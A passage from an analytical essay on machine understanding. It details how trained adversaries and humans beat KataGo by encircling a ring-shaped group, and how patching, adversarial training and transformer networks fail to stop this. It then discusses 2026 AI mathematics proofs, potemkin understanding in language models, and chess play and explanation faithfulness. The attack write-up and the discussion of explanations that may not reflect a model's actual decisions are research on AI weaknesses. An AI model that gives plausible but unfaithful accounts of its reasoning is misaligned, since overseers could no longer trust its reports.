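The researchers repeated the training against the patched program. Training the second adversary took a little under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it wins by capturing one very large group. It also beats the unpatched KataGo (see table). It used 600 visits per move throughout.

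| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already stronger than any human at 128 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary plays Go at a beginner's level, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang, a novice, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a beginner's rank.

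### One game, step by step

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. White, the adversary, opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere, White plays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
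3. From move 74, White begins to surround the black stones near the square. Over more than 100 moves, these black stones link up into a ring around the square, and White's stones close in around the ring from outside.
4. Until move 189, Black can save the ring with one straightforward move and win by a huge margin. Someone who has played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
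5. After that, nothing can save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black never recovers.

The white square is dead only if Black has time to capture it. The white stones also take up space the ring might have used to make two eyes. If the ring runs out of liberties first, White captures the whole ring and the square survives.

In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer prevent it.

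Search can correct the error if it reaches a position where the ring is captured. Until then, the program scores positions with the same value network that misjudges the ring. Wang's team took ten positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move but had missed it with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight. However, the adversary adapted to stronger search by setting traps that close earlier. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in games with much less search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

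### Copying the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open program, when each had 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

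A match in July 2026 suggests how large this advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he was the one who received the extra stones, two in each game. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had asked for two because he thought humans could not beat AI in an even game. In the deciding game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he avoided aggressive fighting and concentrated on territory, an ordinary way to protect a lead. Pelrine was a much weaker player, but he knew where the program's judgment failed.

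Other players have also used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained adversary transferred less well than the attack itself, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This was partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's. Even so, the best human players almost never beat these programs.

None of these tests involved AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private copy of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that they won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. AlphaGo used a similar network and may have had the ring weakness too, but nobody has shown that it did.

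### A faulty count or missing practice?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the network learned a shortcut for counting liberties that fails on groups that form a ring. The attacked networks are convolutional, so each layer mostly updates a point on the board from the points next to it, and information about a distant stone travels one step at a time. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone in one direction and adding each stone's liberties along the way.

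Suppose four stones, A, B, C and D, stand in a row. A touches one liberty, C touches two others, and B and D touch none. B receives 1 from the left and 2 from the right, for a correct total of 3. D receives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 from the left, which is also correct.

In a ring, the message has no end point, so it counts the same liberties again on each lap. If the ring has three liberties, the running count reaches 3 after one lap and 6 after two. Suppose the white group outside has five liberties. The ring would win the race to capture if it had six liberties, but it loses with three, so a network that computes 6 gives a low value to the move that would save the ring.

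To avoid this, a network would have to track which liberties it has already counted, which would use more of its capacity. The simpler method is right almost all the time. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

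There is good evidence that rings are responsible. Wang's team broke a ring in a real position by changing the colour of a single stone. The edit didn't affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu found the same pattern in positions he edited himself, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo made the same misjudgments when he tested them.

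The counting mechanism is less certain. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the Go player RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had generalised, and Wu agreed that his own explanation was "not proven". Wu relies partly on KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. He can edit a position one connection at a time and check which edit makes the prediction for a group wrong. This identifies what the network gets wrong, but not the calculation that produces the error. He was over 70% confident that the main reason is convolution combined with a shortage of examples.

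*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) attributes these losses to self-play. A program that plays only against itself learns from the positions its own habits produce. If neither copy ever tries to surround a ring of stones, neither loses that way, so training doesn't correct the weakness. In theory, idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game.

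These two explanations can both be true, since a shortcut survives only if training rarely penalizes it. They differ on the role of the network's design. If convolution is essential to the error, a non-convolutional network should not make the error.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the improved networks. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this defence and two others would hold against an attacker that also kept training.

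| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, version of May 2024 | A longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Seeded positions, version of December 2023 | The "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

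The seeded positions protected KataGo against the rings it had trained on, but not against a bigger, oblong one. Humans find all these rings about equally easy to handle.

In the gift attack, which needs no ring, the adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo gives up two of its own for no benefit. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but here the recapture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which is forbidden by superko, a wider version of the ko rule. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves it makes illegal. Additional search works better against the gift attack than against the ring attack.

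In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a copy of KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved copy. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker. The ninth attacker still won 42% of its games, even with KataGo at 65,536 visits, and its training had used only 26% as much compute as KataGo's. The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. A separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5% as much training compute as KataGo, won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to defend against them.

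The third defence tested whether convolution was responsible for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which lets any point on the board exchange information directly with any other. They estimate that it plays at the level of the top human professionals with 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals but lost most of its games to the retrained ring attack, and Pelrine beat it by hand. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

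Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Before this test, Wu had said that a transformer might or might not share it. His account of how a convolutional network miscounts might still be right, but the transformer must make its error in another way. *Vision transformer*, another of the team's collections of game records, reports a detail from the professional games that also points to self-play. The program's one loss came after it mishandled a corner sequence known as the flying dagger, a familiar weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness with hand-made training positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

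A shortage of examples only partly explains these losses. Consistent with that explanation, KataGo's predictions for ring positions changed greatly within two months of the first seeded games. But a learner with the general idea of a ring would not need new examples for each size and shape.

KataGo now has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger analysis in 2026 and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for ring attacks. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

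### Would a player who understood groups lose this way?

Many people who watch these games conclude that KataGo never understood groups at all. Written out, their argument has three premises:

1. A player who understands groups can tell that a large group is in danger, at least when a beginner could.
2. KataGo repeatedly fails to do this when the group forms a large ring.
3. Nothing other than a lack of understanding explains the failure.

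If all three premises are true, KataGo doesn't understand groups. The experiments establish the second for the versions tested, so the dispute is about the other two.

One reply to the first premise is that understanding comes in degrees. RobertJasiek remarks that human understanding has gaps too, possibly in different places. KataGo judges groups correctly in nearly every ordinary game, and we would say that a person who did this understood groups, despite an occasional mistake. This refutes the claim that KataGo understands nothing about groups.

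However, human players' gaps usually lie in difficult positions, and a ring isn't difficult. The rule of capture doesn't depend on a group's shape, so anyone who understands what a liberty is can apply it to a ring. In the online discussion of Wu's explanation, one reader concluded that KataGo had learned something very close to the concept of a liberty but distinct from it. If Wu is right, KataGo's count works wherever there is no large ring, much as EQUATION's formula for falling balls works wherever the air makes little difference.

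The defence experiments make the gap look more serious. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo needed a great many training games to learn to handle some rings, and it still lost to others. The Manhattan model, with its incoherent map, would probably also need piecemeal correction.

#### Illusions

People make systematic mistakes too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, but we don't conclude that people don't understand length. A ring might similarly be an illusion for KataGo that persists in its network however well it understands groups.

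The analogy fits the network without search, which judges at a glance. But a person who has measured the lines stops relying on how they look. In KataGo, search is the equivalent of measuring, because it applies the exact rules of capture to future positions. Search corrected eight of the ten judgments described above but failed on all five positions that were given a billion visits, whereas a person who knows about the ring needs to count the liberties only once.

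The comparison is also unfair to KataGo in one respect. Its opponent trained over an enormous number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can test a grandmaster this way, and perhaps a grandmaster who could not learn between games would also have some strange weaknesses. It seems unlikely that a novice could exploit them in game after game, but no experiment has settled this.

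#### Performance and competence

The third premise leaves out a distinction linguists make between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence and still know the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's strange failures may be superficial and need not mean it lacks the underlying capacity.

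Researchers let KataGo search more to test whether it loses merely because it lacks time. This helped, but the adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo had more than an hour for each move.

Another possible obstacle is interference inside the network, as when the late layers of Leela's chess network overrode a winning move from its middle layers. That was a failure of performance, because the network had already computed the right move. Wang's team compared KataGo's activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions in which the ring was broken, and found large differences in a few groups of activations in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same activations. This shows where the error has its strongest effects, but nobody has found a correct judgment of the ring that other parts of the network override.

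Until someone does, the third premise is more secure than the first. The argument then supports a narrower conclusion, that KataGo doesn't understand large rings. The two main accounts of understanding agree on this. On a model-based account, the network misrepresents whether a ring is safe. On an ability-based account, the program can't do with rings what it does with other groups, and practice on some rings did not give it that ability for the rest.

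## Where language models solve hard problems and fail easy ones

KataGo beats professional Go players but misjudges rings of stones that a beginner could save. Language models are uneven in a similar way, but over a much wider range of subjects. In 2026 they solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but still gave wrong answers to some questions that nearly any adult can answer.

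### Research mathematics in 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long make four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus whose short diagonal is also one unit long makes five. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model found a better one, which gains roughly 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. The gain compounds, so 70 doublings would about double the number of pairs per point.

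Larger results followed. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. On October 6 it released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. In The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich says a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", one of the field's highest honours.

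Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns how waves focus, and implies that extreme focusing can't last long. People had already proved it in two dimensions. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the models proved it in every dimension on October 18, and that a day later there was a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

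On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 to explain how prime numbers are spread along the number line. He linked the primes to the points where the zeta function equals zero, and the hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on one straight line. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

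### What the models contributed

Memorised answers may partly explain a high score on a bar exam, but they can't explain the result here, because no answer was known.

Guessing is a better explanation. A model can propose many flawed arguments, and a checker can throw out all but the correct one. But the number of possible arguments grows as fast as the number of possible games of Go. If each step of a proof offered ten sensible continuations and the proof needed 100 steps, there would be 10^100 arguments to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which it converts very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. A search that small only works if the model is good at telling promising steps from useless ones, as AlphaGo's policy network does with moves.

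The same analysis shows roughly how often the method fails. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. It claims full solutions for 63% of those, or roughly 234, which is about 6% of the problems it posed. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The failures take little away from the successes, since specialists had failed to solve any of these problems. It matters more that OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, outsiders can read the finished argument but know little about how the model reached it.

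Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who studied the Erdős result, writes that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to bet against Erdős, want to move his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. The model met all these conditions, and Bloom credits it with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a great deal of technical machinery. Will Sawin's explanation of the key step suggests that patience and knowledge don't fully account for the result. The obvious generalisation takes one richer number system and uses larger and larger pieces of it, but this only gives Erdős's bound again. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. Sawin writes that it wasn't obvious to any human why this would work.

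Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many familiar ideas that people "had toyed with" but never put together. He thinks the proof of the full hypothesis has completely different ingredients. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is a new theory and how much is a clever use of existing techniques.

In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the direction of that proof by finding a simpler setting in which two different ideas already worked together. He then guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem, and he writes that what Claude did after that left him in awe. His example involves theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof applies them in a chain, and Claude proposed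 the chain's length. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, the length is √X, so a count up to a million needs a chain of 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge, a mathematician, and Claude, a language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis together. Chen and colleagues would call the pair a distributed system. Alpöge contributed the plan, and Claude supplied some of the decisive steps, which it couldn't have done if it only rephrased its partner's ideas.

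### Correct proofs that nobody can explain

Many mathematicians nevertheless say the proofs have taught them little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript "is not written for humans". Kevin Buzzard, who helped check the Riemann proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge admits he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the number theorist Frank Calegari says having a proof and understanding it are now clearly different things. People used to get both at once, because somebody had to follow an argument to check it.

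The complaint matters to mathematicians because, as Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, their subject is about understanding and not just answers. Hardly any mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, but they wanted to know why it was true and hoped that a proof would supply ideas for other problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. If Cohn is right, correct proofs alone wouldn't be enough to solve mathematics.

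But these complaints are about what people understand. The 17 million lines can be baffling to people whether or not the model understands its proof. A student might follow every line of a proof without seeing why it works, and a good mathematician who does see why might still write it up terribly.

Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is a compact representation seems to count against Claude, whose 17-million-line proof is about the least compact ever written. But length is a poor measure of compactness in Lean, because the code has to spell out background that a number theorist would take for granted. Alpöge also says the code "is full of garbage" that he should have cleaned up, and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. If a model could find the short version itself and identify the unnecessary parts of the long one, that would be much better evidence of understanding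 than the proof.

The evidence is more favourable on Woodward's question, "What if things had been different?" Alpöge says the method extends easily to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, and he and Claude proved that too. An argument that worked for one function only by accident would probably fail for others. But some of the credit belongs to Alpöge, and nobody has reported a systematic test of whether a model can predict which changes to a problem would break its proof.

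On an ability-based account of understanding, the proofs therefore establish a great deal, because the models can handle new cases in parts of mathematics at a level few people reach, and neither a stored table nor blind search explains this. On a model-based account, the proofs are strong indirect evidence of understanding. It is hard to see how a system could pick good steps through such a large space without representing how the objects are related, but researchers would have to look inside the system to confirm that it does.

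### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

The inference from a hard test to understanding works well for people. Someone who passes a well-designed exam in game theory almost certainly understands its basic ideas. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why that is, and whether the reason applies to machines. (Vafa also ran the Manhattan experiment.)

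Their answer is that people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, so examiners can pick a few questions that catch every common mistake. A haiku, for example, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways, with some misremembering the pattern as 5-8-5 and others accepting any poem with three lines.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 6-7-5 poem? |
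|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who misremembers the pattern | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A possible machine | Yes | No | Yes |

One question is enough to test these people, because any of them who rejects the 5-8-5 poem must have the correct interpretation. The machine in the last row also rejects that poem, but it accepts one with six syllables in its first line. It passed the exam because the examiner had no reason to check for that mistake.

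Mancoridis and colleagues state this generally. An interpretation is a function f that takes any relevant piece of text and returns 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

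A test built from S is valid for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h, the set that humans can have, or lies inside it. A model may answer every question in S correctly even though its interpretation f differs from the correct one, f\*. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Each question outside S that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

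Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to write text in that scheme, its words didn't rhyme. Asked about those words, it correctly answered that they didn't rhyme. Suppose the first three lines of a verse end in "day", "moon" and "grey". Someone who can state the rule knows that the last line needs a word like "soon". They might fail to think of one, but they would hardly write "night", leave it there, and then agree that "night" and "moon" don't rhyme.

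The main experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to complete three more tasks involving that concept.

| Task | Example | Reported rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | About 28% |
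| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a poem so that it becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in writing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got all of its game-theory examples wrong. However, each model wrote only about ten examples in each of these subjects.

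A wrong answer could mean that a model has a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its 320 texts. The average across models was 11%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini at 1.5%.

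#### How much the potemkin results establish

The most common objection is that people also define concepts better than they apply them. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't recognise an example. If so, a definition was never a keystone for people, and the comparison with models fails. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this and ran a simulation that also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, which helped only modestly. But their standard for success was ten further correct answers, which somebody who is right 95% of the time would meet only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

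"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" doesn't measure how often people who can define these concepts misuse them. It relies on selected examples of models making mistakes that people wouldn't make, which show that such mistakes occur but not how common they are. Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. The psychological questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the one most of the three experts chose. The game-theory tasks sometimes required every number in a table of payoffs to be different, so a model could understand the game and still fail by repeating a number.

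Another objection, that the scoring doubles the error rate, applies only to classification, where guessing would be right half the time and scores are scaled so that guessing counts as 1. For generating and editing, 0.40 means that 40% of answers were wrong, so halving all three numbers makes the models look better than they were.

The doubling also affects a second, automated test. Each model answered questions from a standard exam, wrote new questions about the same concepts, answered those, and graded its own answers. The reported rate of 0.62 means that the grade was unexpected 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. I would be cautious about that label, because the models also graded answers into which they had been told to insert a subtle error. If the insertion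 failed, a correct grade would look like a contradiction. The results for o3-mini suggest some problem of this kind, since it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but did so 33% of the time on the automated test.

The self-contradictions are the hardest results to dismiss because they don't depend on a comparison with people or on an expert's opinion. They show that GPT-4o lacked a stable grasp of many concepts it could define. The figures describe models from before the recent advances in mathematics, and the reasoning models' low rates of self-contradiction suggest that this weakness may shrink with training.

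### Easy questions, asked more than once

Language models were once known for a similar weakness in arithmetic. In July 2024, ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* said that a chatbot would probably explain correctly how to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) and then get the multiplication wrong. It also said AI was a long way from solving problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unsolved for another 28 months.

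Language models have also improved quickly on expert exams. In January 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the models of the time had failed. Most of the questions require specialist knowledge. The best score at launch was 8.3%. By February 2026 it was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

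Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents 544 elementary questions, some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. In one, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam measures whether a model can answer a question, and slight variations of it, correctly every time instead of just once. Google reports that the leading models improved significantly over the six months before the launch, but it also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

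Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can distinguish fixed errors from random ones. Suppose a model answers 98% of simple questions correctly on a single try. If it failed the same 2% every time, it would still answer 98% of the questions correctly on all ten of ten tries. If it instead had an independent 2% chance of error on every try, it would answer only about 82% (0.98^10) of them correctly all ten times. KataGo's failure on rings is fixed, because it recurs whenever somebody builds the right ring.

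Occasional slips look more like failures of performance than of competence. People make them too, so a fair comparison is with a person who answers the same simple questions repeatedly, not with a perfect score. But a chatbot that is right on most tries is less useful than it sounds to someone who relies on it every day, because they can't tell whether a given answer is right.

An easy question can also require several abilities. To answer the neon sign question, a model has to read the words, find the third letter of each and identify its colour. If it misreads a colour, more reasoning based on that colour won't correct the answer.

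### Shallow, alien or several abilities?

Wide reading with only shallow understanding could explain the potemkin results, because definitions appear in thousands of places, while a new example has to be made up. It doesn't explain the proofs, because reading accounts for how a model knows the tools of number theory, but not how it found the step that Sawin describes, which nobody had written down.

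The test for self-contradiction helps distinguish a confused model from one that understands concepts in an alien way, whose mistakes (F_l) would simply differ from people's (F_h). A model with a strange but stable idea of slant rhyme would write strange examples and then accept them. GPT-4o rejected its own examples too often for that, so its trouble was confusion. A model like o3-mini, which rarely contradicted itself, could in principle have stable concepts that differ from ours.

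In mathematics, the models' methods may be more alien than their ideas. No person has the patience to try so many approaches with so much technical knowledge at hand. But Keating recognised many of the ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is sure that mathematicians could use the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers for all sorts of new things if they came to understand them. He may be too confident about all 372, but if he is even partly right, people can learn at least some of the ideas, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's.

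Most of the evidence fits the explanation that a language model has many abilities, which training develops to very different degrees. A colour-blind number theorist would fail the question about the neon sign, but that would be no reason to doubt her understanding of prime numbers, because reading colours off a photograph has little to do with analysing the zeta function. Beckmann and Queloz similarly propose that different mechanisms handle different questions.

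Separate abilities would also explain why models do so well in mathematics and programming, where training can rely on answers that a machine can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond such abstract subjects, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Training a model to plan weddings can't rely on a proof checker such as Lean.

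This explanation has a limit. Defining ABAB and writing a verse in ABAB are different abilities, but they concern the same concept, and someone who understands it should have both. Part of the trouble may be that rhyme depends on sound, which a model that works on written tokens has only indirect information about, but that can't explain the mistakes in game theory. On an ability-based account, GPT-4o understood rhyme schemes only partly, however well it defined them or performed in other subjects.

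People's abilities are uneven too, but they are related closely enough that an exam can test a few and infer others. Almost anyone who can prove a theorem in number theory can also follow a simple instruction twice in a row, so an examiner doesn't need to test that. A language model may be able to prove the theorem but not follow the instruction reliably. Its results on hard problems are good evidence about those problems but weak evidence about easy ones, so easy problems need separate, repeated tests.

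## Playing well and explaining well

AlphaGo made superb moves without giving reasons, while GPT-4o defined rhyme schemes that it couldn't follow. Teachers usually check whether pupils understand something by asking them to explain it, assuming that pupils can explain what they understand and will get stuck on what they don't. This assumption works fairly well for pupils, but it has exceptions in both directions. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and a chess coach may explain positions better than a pupil who regularly beats him.

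Chess is a good domain for studying the gap between how well a machine plays and how well it explains its play, because a strong engine can grade every move. Explanations are harder to grade, since one that sounds right may have little to do with the position.

### How strong chatbots are at chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

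1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a player rated 400 points above has 91%. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change these scores, so ratings from separate groups of players aren't comparable. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that on the chess website Lichess, the median rating is 2730 for Grandmasters, the highest title in chess, and 2470 for FIDE Masters, two titles lower.

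In July 2026, *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues) reported results for 13 language models that had played over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. In October, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated Lichess ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines of known strength. With so few games, the estimates could be off by a hundred points or more, but a player that loses to random moves would be rated far lower.

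Not all of this difference is progress, because chatbots released around the same time differ widely in chess skill. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments that Google DeepMind runs with the website Kaggle. Among the leading models of February 2026, the best was rated 1,325 points above the worst, so it could expect to beat it in practically every game. A model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and it forfeits if it fails four times in a row to give a legal one. The weaker models chose more illegal moves as games went on. They receive the position again every turn, so they can't simply have forgotten it, but late positions are probably less like the ones people write about.

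Newer chatbots are stronger. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models on a scale that puts the weakest at zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chess with 1648 points. That is 333 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives it an expected score of 87% against that model. If the gap were the same on the Lichess scale, which nobody has tested, Gemini 4 Carbon would be close to the median International Master, the title just below Grandmaster.

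Dedicated engines are still much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues' eight opponents included Stockfish, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. With 100 positions, it was rated 2085, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. With 3,000, it was rated 2838, above the median Grandmaster. Without a limit, it examines millions of positions per second. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that on a separate list comparing engines with each other, Stockfish had 3652 points in April 2026 and Leela Chess Zero had 3444.

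### Recovering a move from its explanation

A faithful explanation reports what produced a decision, whereas a merely plausible one only sounds as if it does. A chatbot could choose a move for one reason and write a convincing paragraph about another. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked for evidence of the difference with 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess:

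1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose a move for each puzzle and explained it.
2. A program removed every explicit mention of a move from the explanation.
3. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the remaining text and tried to work out which move the explanation was about.

If an explanation gives the reasons for a move, a reader should be able to recover the move from it. Parfenova calls this recoverability. Each puzzle has a correct solution, so the decoder's answer could match the move GPT-4.1-mini chose, the correct move, both or neither.

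| Decoder | Named GPT-4.1-mini's own move | Named the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

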